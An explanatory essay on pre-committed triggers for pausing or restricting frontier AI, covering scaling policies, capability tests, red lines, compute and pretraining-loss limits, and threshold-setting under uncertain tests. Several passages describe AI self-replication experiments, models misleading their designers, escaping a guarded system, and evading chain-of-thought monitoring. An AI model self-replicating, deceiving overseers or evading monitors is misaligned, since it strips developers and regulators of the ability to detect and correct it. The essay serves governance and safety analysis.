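# Pre-committed evidential triggers for pausing or restricting AI systems

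## What a pre-committed trigger is and where the idea came from

A pre-committed trigger is a rule, agreed before the evidence arrives, that requires someone to halt work on an AI system, restrict its use or add safeguards if a stated observation is made about it. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish many such rules in their safety frameworks, which are policies that link the safeguards a model needs to what it can do. The usual form is the if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model.

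Developers cannot tell exactly what a new model will be able to do until they have trained it, and some of its new abilities could help a user do serious harm. With a pre-committed trigger, a company decides before the model exists which test results would stop its launch. This is meant to prevent an argument about what the results mean when the money is already spent and the launch date is approaching.

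A trigger has six parts. The *indicator* is the quantity or event that someone observes, such as a test score. The *threshold* is the value or described condition at which action is required. The *interpretation* is a statement, written in advance, of what a given result will be taken to show. The *adjudicator* is the person or body who decides whether the system has crossed the threshold. The *action* is what the developer must do if it has. The *amendment rule* specifies who may change any of these parts and how.

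Suppose a company promises to pause if a model scores above 50% on a test of hacking skill. The promise specifies an indicator, a threshold and an action. It leaves open whether a score of 48% counts as safe if the testers spent only an afternoon on the test, who approves the score, and whether the board may raise the threshold to 70% the week before launch.

### A worked example

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He considered a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and fewer still would want to use it. A model that could coach anyone through the work would remove the limit on expertise.

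Karnofsky puts the "tripwire" at the point where a malicious actor advised by the model would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. As a rough guide, the actor might have a college education, six months and $50,000 but no deep expertise, and "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, with the toll of Covid-19 as one reference point.

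Once a model has this capability, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even store the model, which probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. For a model without the capability, the rule requires only the testing.

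The hard part of a pre-committed trigger is telling whether its condition has been met. Developers use capability evaluations to test what a model can do. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's policy, defined them in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) as tests of whether a model could do a task "if it were trying to". He thought that nobody yet knew how to test reliably whether a model would actually try.

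The ideal evaluation for Karnofsky's tripwire would give the model to one group of novices, withhold it from another, and count how many in each group succeeded. That experiment is too dangerous to run, so testers can instead give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat, learn from the transcripts where advice helps most, and use them to write automated questions. The most common method in 2024, and the cheapest, was to quiz the model on chemistry and biology.

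A quiz is much easier than the real task, so a low score is stronger evidence than a high one. A model that does badly is unlikely to be a competent weapons adviser, while one that does well may or may not be. Even a low score can mislead, because better prompting or further training may bring out an ability that the testers missed, and a high score may come from memorising similar questions. If a trigger uses the quiz as its indicator and nobody has written down what a good score means, the hardest decision has not yet been made. Karnofsky's partial remedy is a buffer that requires the safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

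The primer is less specific about who decides. It says that two companies planned to involve their boards or staff in key decisions, and predicts that the scheme will depend in the long run on qualified outside auditors and on regulation. Anthropic could amend its first policy by publishing the change and getting the board's approval. Paul Christiano, a researcher whose ideas lay behind that policy, called this "much better than nothing" in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), but wanted effective independent oversight.

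### Why anyone would commit early

Companies are willing to commit to restrictions in advance partly because the strictest conditions apply only to future models. Hubinger argued that companies and governments give up possible future gains much more readily than gains they already have. Pausing today would stop products and research already under way, whereas a company gives up almost nothing now by promising to pause in two years if a test comes out a certain way.

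There is reason to be wary of a company's promise to pause, because the promise becomes hard to keep just when the trigger is met, and the company can usually still amend it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, recounts how Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in its first policy. The company did so in 2026, arguing that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers would take the lead.

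Early commitment also lets people who disagree about present danger agree on a rule. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can sign expecting the rule to take effect then, while someone who thinks the danger is decades away, or imaginary, can sign expecting it to require only some testing. The evaluation organisation METR made this its leading argument in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the post that set out its idea, on the condition that the evaluations are accurate enough. That condition matters a great deal, because if the test results are unclear, each signatory has every reason to read them in line with what they already believed.

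Triggers are also useful in political argument. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, called for "evidence-based" policy and pointed out that no AI system had yet caused a catastrophe. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, replied that nobody should want that kind of evidence, and that an if-then rule is evidence-based in a more useful sense because no restriction starts until a test result justifies it. On this view, people who ask for evidence should say what evidence would change their minds.

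### Conditional or immediate pauses

Conditional pauses competed with another proposal from the start. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Hubinger found the demand for a pause too vague to act on. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea of what would end it, so they should write that condition into a scaling policy and campaign for the policy.

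What is striking about the case for conditional pauses is how much its advocates conceded. Christiano wrote that the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately. Karnofsky, in *We're not ready* (2023), put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at somewhere between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon and on something like the current path, and said that if everyone shared his views there would be a global pause at once, backed by regulation. (He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

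They objected to the pause they expected to get in practice. It might bind some countries and not others, or ban large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, so that progress would jump when the ban ended. Christiano thought a pause in the West alone, with no limit on new computing hardware, would have an ambiguous effect on risk. He thought good scaling policies might cut the risk roughly tenfold, though he considered it fair to complain that a company running even a 1% risk of extinction is not being "responsible". They and the supporters of an immediate pause were fairly close on which course would be safest if everyone cooperated, and disagreed largely about what governments and companies could be brought to do.

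The main objection is that a conditional pause comes too late. Several readers raised it in the comments under *RSPs are pauses done right*. One pointed out that the scheme assumes a substantial period in which models are capable enough to set off the tests but not to cause a catastrophe. If a model can jump past that stage, the developer learns of the danger only when the catastrophe happens. Another reply, *Making safety commitments conditional on risks is nice*, distinguished between two things that proponents had blurred, commitments conditional on risks and commitments conditional on the risks "that we notice". Evaluations, on this argument, can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

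Hubinger answered that testers can make capability evaluations reliable by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the task to see how well it could do. He also expected dangerous abilities to arrive together, so measuring any of them would give warning of the rest. Karnofsky conceded more, accepting that the framework would probably never be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

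The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, reports that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model over a threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution. The warnings came before any harm, as the scheme requires. These cases provide little evidence about systems that might act against their developers' wishes, which worry the critics most.

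Lawmaking can also cause delay. Transformer warned that if lawmakers wait for a model to cross a tripwire and then need another 24 months to pass a law, the law may come too late. A trigger saves time only if the duty to act already exists when the evidence comes in. In early 2025, a commenter on Hubinger's essay thought its title was wrong for voluntary policies but perhaps roughly right for policies enforced by international regulation.

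### From one proposal to a dozen frameworks

The idea became public within a week in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* into effect on 19 September, crediting Christiano and ARC Evals, as METR was then called. METR's own post, published on 26 September, asked developers to cover five things: the limits beyond which scaling would be unsafe, the protections needed, the evaluations that would give early warning, the response if protections fell behind, and accountability, including how the policy itself could change. The post did not list interpretation of the evidence as a separate item. METR asked which observations "would indicate" danger, as though choosing an observation also determined how to interpret it.

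Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. The company placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable for them to matter much. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at 50% of a listed set of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help. Only the second criterion had a numerical threshold. Anthropic, which described the approach as "building the airplane while flying it", left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training any level 3 model.

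OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and the coding start-up Magic with a policy in July 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). By then governments had taken up the idea. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea secured commitments from 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) reports that each company agreed to publish a framework stating when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" and, in the extreme, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

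The list of signatories grew to twenty, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of them, including all three Chinese companies, had published no framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the frameworks of the other twelve.

The twelve companies' if-then commitments cover similar dangers, mostly weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, but the actions they require vary a good deal, and not all are promises to stop development. OpenAI's "Critical" level requires a halt to development until safeguards catch up, and Meta's top level also requires development to stop. Amazon commits to withholding a model from the public unless it has suitable safeguards. At NVIDIA, the highest risk score leads to a detailed assessment and a decision by an independent committee, such as the company's own AI ethics committee.

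Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The scores were low, which they thought natural for such a young field. But they also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or check afterwards whether it had kept its word.

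METR, one of the groups behind the first policies, wanted developers to work out which protections they would need and when. It did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation, but it wanted them to serve as practice for it. Introducing the third version of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) described similar original aims. It had wanted to create pressure inside the company to build safeguards in time, set an example that other companies and lawmakers would copy, and build more agreement about the risks.

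Anthropic says the internal pressure worked. It had to meet its level 3 standard before it could release more capable models, so it developed classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and put the full set of safeguards into force in May 2025. California, New York and the European Union have partly followed this example by moving to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but a duty to publish a framework is considerably weaker than a duty to stop at a particular threshold.

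Agreement about the risks mostly did not emerge. Anthropic had expected that when a model reached an important threshold, the company could use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act as well. But it found its preset levels "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. When models came close to a threshold, the company's own staff could not say for certain whether the models had crossed it. Anthropic added safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but this uncertainty left it with little evidence to show sceptical competitors or legislators.

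## Which observations can serve as triggers

Anthropic's levels proved ambiguous partly because they depended on what a model can do, which gets harder to determine as models improve. A rule could instead depend on how a model behaves, whether AI has already caused harm, how much computing went into training, or how fast the technology is advancing. The table roughly compares the possible observations, ordered from those that come earliest to those that come last.

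| Indicator | When it can fire | How easy it is to measure | How closely it tracks danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Easy for the developer, harder for outsiders | Loosely, and more loosely as algorithms improve |
| Pace of progress | While the next model is still in development | Depends on the metric; much of the data is secret | Indirectly, as a warning of dangers nobody has yet named |
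| Capabilities | After training, ideally before release | Cheap for easy tests, slow and costly for decisive ones | Closely, for dangers somebody has thought of |
| Behaviour | When a model first acts badly, in a test or in use | Hard without an agreed test | Very closely, if the behaviour is what it seems |
| Incidents | After the harm | Obvious for large disasters, murky for espionage | Directly |

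The early indicators are mostly the loose ones, so a rule that acts in good time will sometimes stop a harmless model.

### Capabilities

Most published triggers depend on capabilities, but the companies that wrote them explained little about how they chose them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria. The capability must pose a plausible threat, meaning that a widely available model with that capability would add to the risks society already faces. The safeguards must be difficult, since a developer can adopt easy ones at once without an if-then rule. The potential damage must be enormous, with a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The description of the capability must be definite enough to guide the design of a test. Finally, the capability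 should be one that might arrive fairly soon.

He ended up with six candidates:

- advising a non-expert on a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, as in his earlier primer;
- raising the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states to the level that a well-funded team of top experts could reach in 2023;
- raising such a state's hacking operations to the level of the best intelligence services;
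- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software vulnerabilities;
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective, for example in votes changed per dollar;
- doing all the work of a top AI company's main research teams for a similar cost, or by any other means making AI progress dramatically faster than in 2022–2024.

Karnofsky thought the case was stronger for some of the six capabilities than for others. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage, but many years pass without anything like it, and defenders can use the same AI to find and patch their own weaknesses. For persuasion, he allowed that the best response might be to let everyone use the model, because a ban would leave it to people willing to break the rules. The trigger for that capability would start a review with no predetermined outcome.

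His most useful suggestion is the "limit eval", the hardest test of a capability that anyone could in practice run within a year or so. For hacking, experts as skilled as those a middling state employs would use the model to attack organisations that had agreed to be targets. For persuasion, a professional would try to use AI to change votes for far less than television advertising costs. A model that passes may still be harmless in the real world, but since no better test is available, the developer should assume a strong possibility that the danger is real and act on it. Testers can then design tests that are easier to run, based on things a model would have to do to pass the limit eval.

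This works well while models fail the cheap tests. Karnofsky warned that these tests would eventually provide neither reassurance nor a clear sign of danger, and later evidence supports him. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) describe the problem in the title of their November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Developers therefore need the slow, expensive tests just as they have less time to run them between models.

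### Red lines and the self-replication dispute

A trigger can also depend on what a model does, such as copying itself without permission or deceiving its developers. Campaigners tend to call such limits red lines, though their lists usually include capabilities as well.

The best-known list comes from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together Chinese and Western scientists. The signers, among them the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, wrote that no AI system should:

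- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

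Tests of the other lines depend on the line on deception, because a good result means little if the model can hide what it can do. The other lines are loosely worded, so somebody has to decide, for instance, when a gain in influence is "undue". The signers knew this and called for methods of testing the lines to be developed before there was a material risk of a model crossing one.

Nine months later, in December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that AI systems had crossed the red line on self-replication, though there was still no agreed test for it. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* reported that two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had created a separate working copy of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. In 2025 the group reported the same ability in 11 of 32 systems.

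Meta and Alibaba kept offering the models, and no government intervened. OpenAI and Google had already rated the risk of self-replication by their own leading models as low. Sceptics replied to the Fudan team that copying files on a computer the model can already use freely is not very difficult, and that the real worry is a model that can escape a guarded system, obtain its own computing power and survive attempts to shut it down. Britain's AI Security Institute tested abilities of that kind separately in 2025 with a benchmark called RepliBench. It concluded that current models could do many of the component tasks but were not yet a credible threat.

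The two sides disagreed more about what the red line meant than about what the models had done. "Copy itself" can mean either duplicating files or escaping from a laboratory. Researchers who told a model to copy itself had arguably even given the human approval that the Beijing wording requires. Anthropic's first policy, by contrast, tied a similar danger to success at 50% of a listed set of tasks. That number may have been badly chosen, but people could have argued about it before seeing any results.

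In September 2025, more than 200 public figures and more than 70 organisations launched the next large campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, during the UN General Assembly. They urged governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call included examples, such as self-replication and AI control of nuclear weapons, but left governments to choose the lines and write the tests. As of early December 2026, governments appear to have reached no such agreement. American companies have made a much looser agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with their own government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes it as an agreement to establish safety standards and best practices, in a comment reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

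### Incidents

A disaster settles most arguments about whether a danger is real, but only after the harm is done. Whether that is too late depends on how bad the first incident is likely to be. Incidents can serve as triggers for harms that start small and repeat, such as the fraud Karnofsky discusses. If criminals start using AI to commit fraud on a large scale, the early cases will probably lead banks to spend more on detection, some of it using the same AI, before the losses become enormous. Incidents are very poor triggers for an engineered pandemic, where the first case could cost trillions of dollars.

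Even serious incidents can be hard to measure. Hackers who broke into the US government's Office of Personnel Management stole personnel records, and arguably the worst consequence was the damage to American covert operations in China. Karnofsky does not see how to put a figure on that. Even a grave theft of secrets might never trigger a rule requiring a pause after "$10 billion of damage". If the attackers used AI, someone would also have to judge whether they would have succeeded without it.

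Outsiders may also never hear about small incidents inside a company. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and that these evaluators will report incidents as well as check safety practices. An incident trigger needs independent reporting of this kind, because otherwise a company would be responsible for reporting the event that restricts it.

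### Compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training begins, which makes it the earliest of the indicators. Lawmakers also like that it is a single figure. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses the same number. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. Crossing these thresholds brings duties such as testing, reporting or publishing a safety framework, but does not require a developer to stop.

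The objection is that compute measures effort, and developers keep getting more from the same effort. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that the laws relied on better models coming from larger training runs, while companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason at length before it answers. Caputo also thought that the older approach might be reaching its limits. That was wrong, but the criticism of the laws has held up.

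On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

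This matters a good deal for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. If a developer can build a frontier model with less compute than the monitors look for, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for such plans. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the very largest Claude models to exceed 10^26, so the threshold may still identify the most capable systems. Even then, it misses some models that were at the frontier when released. Lowering the threshold tenfold helps only until algorithms improve by another factor of ten. Compute is still a sensible way to decide which developers have to run tests, but a poor way to decide whether they have to stop.

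### The pace of progress

Rapid progress in AI is itself a warning sign, because safeguards take time to build and nobody knows which abilities will come next. Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research includes a dramatic acceleration "by any mechanism". The difficulty is choosing which measure of speed to use.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, made by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A measure from METR, based on how long a task takes a human, sped up by only 40%, in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that one of four metrics showed no acceleration. That metric came from coding tests that allow a model five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training had not focused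 on. If a treaty had required a pause whenever progress became 50% faster, Epoch's index would have triggered it, but neither of the other two measures would have.

AI companies hold the best evidence about the pace of AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to one of them, and AP (2026) summarized the result as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A rule based on pace would therefore depend on data that competitors must not see and that experts interpret differently.

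### Pretraining loss as a common limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a simpler number. Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. In the second, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and developers reward good results. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts after the first stage alone. For each token in a text it has not seen, testers look up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then take the average:

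loss = average of −ln(*p*)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released loss figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a loss of about 0.904. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 50%.

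Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes a proposal that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. This trigger includes a condition for ending the pause, which many earlier proposals lacked. The proposal has no final threshold or named adjudicator.

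Loss is attractive as a trigger because it can be measured before the second stage of training starts, and it has remained useful as models outgrew one benchmark after another. It also seems to track at least one property that matters for safety. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. A limit on loss also doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which dangerous ability to test for.

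That last advantage is also a weakness. Pachocki says he does not know what the next capabilities will be, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which ones would appear at which level of loss. A limit of 0.7 would be a precaution against unknown dangers rather than a particular one, so it would fail the first of Karnofsky's criteria.

There may be little time to settle on a figure. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since. At the old rate a developer would have taken eleven months to pass through Pachocki's window from 0.7 to 0.68. At the new one it would take about seven weeks. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement,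 and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small.)

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most serious problem with loss is that it does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures below.

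| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, and scored 130, 133 and 140. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper one. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is strong, but a model with a high loss may be strong too.

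Kaplan has an interest in the outcome, but Epoch AI's public index supports his numbers. It gives o3 a score of about 147 and GPT-4.5 about 137, and o3's uncertainty range is entirely above those of GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The step from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 is small enough to be noise. Don't Worry About the Vase found a starker case in OpenAI's data, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Epoch's index scores them at about 126 and 152.

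However, these examples all come from 2023 to 2025, when OpenAI was making most of its progress after pretraining. Pretraining has since picked up again. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November with a large drop in loss and a clear jump in capability over the company's best public model. A limit on loss might well catch much of the progress made in 2027, even though it would have missed most of the progress made in 2024.

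Kaplan's next drawback is that a developer can manipulate the number through the way it trains the model or the format of the test. Under a limit, a developer would want its loss to look high. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example. A very capable model could manage without the letter Z. If it gave Z a probability of zero, its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, so it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice that, but might not notice subtler versions, such as training data that worsens the score in ways that are hard to undo. A developer might also alter the measurement without necessarily cheating, since it might have good technical reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once.

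Honest developers can also report different losses for equally good predictions. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 1.39. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. It has predicted the whole word equally well, but its average loss per token is 0.69. Scoring per character instead would remove this distortion. Each company also currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the companies' loss curves but not their heights. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, and they would have auditors read the training code and data and retrain models to bring out hidden abilities.

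Kaplan's remaining drawback is how companies would respond to a limit. With pretraining capped, they would put more work into reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the pause, so capabilities could jump most of the way back to the old trend when the limit was lifted or somebody broke it. Thieves could also steal the methods in the meantime.

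They still support a limit on loss, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates it, but would prefer one that also restrains research into better training methods. They argue that an incomplete limit still gains time, and that companies could amend it later. This seems right, but it depends on the companies treating the limit as a start. If they treated it as sufficient, they could keep to it while making their models more dangerous by other means.

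### Combining measures

Don't Worry About the Vase complained on 30 November that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative to loss. Four days later Kaplan proposed sharing data on loss and tracking three alternatives: a general capability score taken after all training is complete, such as the Epoch index; direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring; and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures for models that the public cannot use.

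This covers the gap that o3 exposed, and testing for evasion comes much closer to measuring the danger that Pachocki's milestone concerns. Familiar difficulties also return. Capabilities are getting harder to measure, a model that can evade a monitor may be able to hide that ability, and evidence on research speed is the kind that Anthropic redacted.

A trigger that uses several indicators also needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can matter more than the exact limits. For example, with a loss limit of 0.89 and a capability limit of 145, GPT-4.5 and o3 would both be paused if crossing either limit were enough, but neither would be if a model had to cross both.

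## Where to set the line when tests are uncertain

Whatever a rule measures, somebody has to choose the threshold at which it takes effect. Tests do not reliably separate dangerous models from safe ones, so any threshold will sometimes give the wrong result. Lowering it lets fewer dangerous models through but stops more harmless ones.

### The cost of each mistake

Decision theory offers a simple way to weigh these mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *C* the cost of halting a model that is in fact safe, and *L* the loss if a dangerous model goes ahead. A developer that halts pays *C* only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. A developer that carries on pays *L* only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is *p* × *L*. Halting is the cheaper choice when

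(1 − *p*) × *C* < *p* × *L*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a missed danger would be 50 times as bad as a needless halt, then *C* is 1, *L* is 50, and the line is 1/51, or about 2%. A developer that accepts this ratio should halt a model even when it is 97% sure the model is safe.

Most disagreement is about which numbers to use. Nobody can measure *L* for a catastrophe that has not happened. If *L* is 10, the line is about 9%, and if *L* is 1,000, it is about 0.1%, so someone who fears human extinction will want to stop at almost any doubt. *L* should include only the harm that a halt would prevent. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, a halt might prevent only half of the 50, and the line rises to about 4%.

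*C* depends on the action. Pausing all training could make a leading company lose its position, while a filter that blocks questions about pathogens uses some computing power and annoys some biologists. If *C* for the filter is a twentieth of *C* for the pause, the line for switching on the filter is about 0.1%. It therefore makes sense to set several lines for the same danger, with low-*C* precautions starting at a low probability and high-*C* ones at a higher probability.

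### One result, two conclusions

The formula uses the probability that a model is dangerous, which a test result alone doesn't determine. Suppose a model passes a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and correctly clears 90% of safe ones. Before the test, one expert thought there was a 5% chance that the model was dangerous, and another thought 10%.

Out of 1,000 such models, the first expert would expect 50 to be dangerous. The test would miss 10 of those and clear 855 of the 950 safe ones, so 10 of the 865 models that pass would be dangerous, or 1.2%. The second expert would expect 100 to be dangerous. The test would miss 20 of those and clear 810 of the 900 safe ones, so 20 of the 830 models that pass would be dangerous, or 2.4%.

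| Probability of danger before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 30% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 47% |

With the line at 2%, the first expert can release the model and the second cannot, even though they agree about the costs, the accuracy of the test and the score. If the model had failed, both would have wanted to halt it.

With this test and these losses, a pass justifies release only for someone who initially put the probability of danger below about 8%. A company that promises to release any model that passes is therefore assuming that the initial probability was below that level, even if there is no probability in its policy. The test would have to catch 84% of dangerous models for a pass to satisfy the second expert, and about 96% to satisfy someone who started at 30%.

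Real tests are harder to use than this one because nobody knows their error rates. Doctors can try a new diagnostic test on patients they know have the disease, but AI developers have no collection of models known to be catastrophically dangerous. They could only guess that a test catches 80% of such models.

### Early warnings and safety margins

A line also has to allow for time. A model may pass its test just below the dangerous level, and its successors may cross that level before anyone tests again. The developer then needs more time to put safeguards in place. If capability doubles every *d* months, tests come every *m* months and safeguards take *r* months, capability can grow in the meantime by a factor of

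2^((*m* + *r*)/*d*)

An early-warning threshold should therefore be lower than the dangerous level by at least this factor.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses much the same reasoning. Its tests for dangerous capabilities have "alert thresholds", meant to flag that a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of testing. An alert starts preparations but does not stop the model. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. The company judged that the model was still short of the dangerous level, but it began testing for the ability more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

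A worked case can take its growth rate from METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months. The case uses six months as the time between tests, which is the longest gap Anthropic allows between its published risk reports. It also assumes that safeguards take six months to build. This is reasonable, since Luca Righetti, a METR researcher, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that recent filters against weapons questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

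The margin is then a factor of 2^(12/4), or 8. If the danger begins when a model can do a working month's worth of research, about 160 hours, the warning has to come when it can do 20 hours' worth.

| Doubling time | Warning line with tests every 6 months and 6 months to build safeguards | Warning line with tests every 3 months and safeguards ready |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 49 hours | 119 hours |
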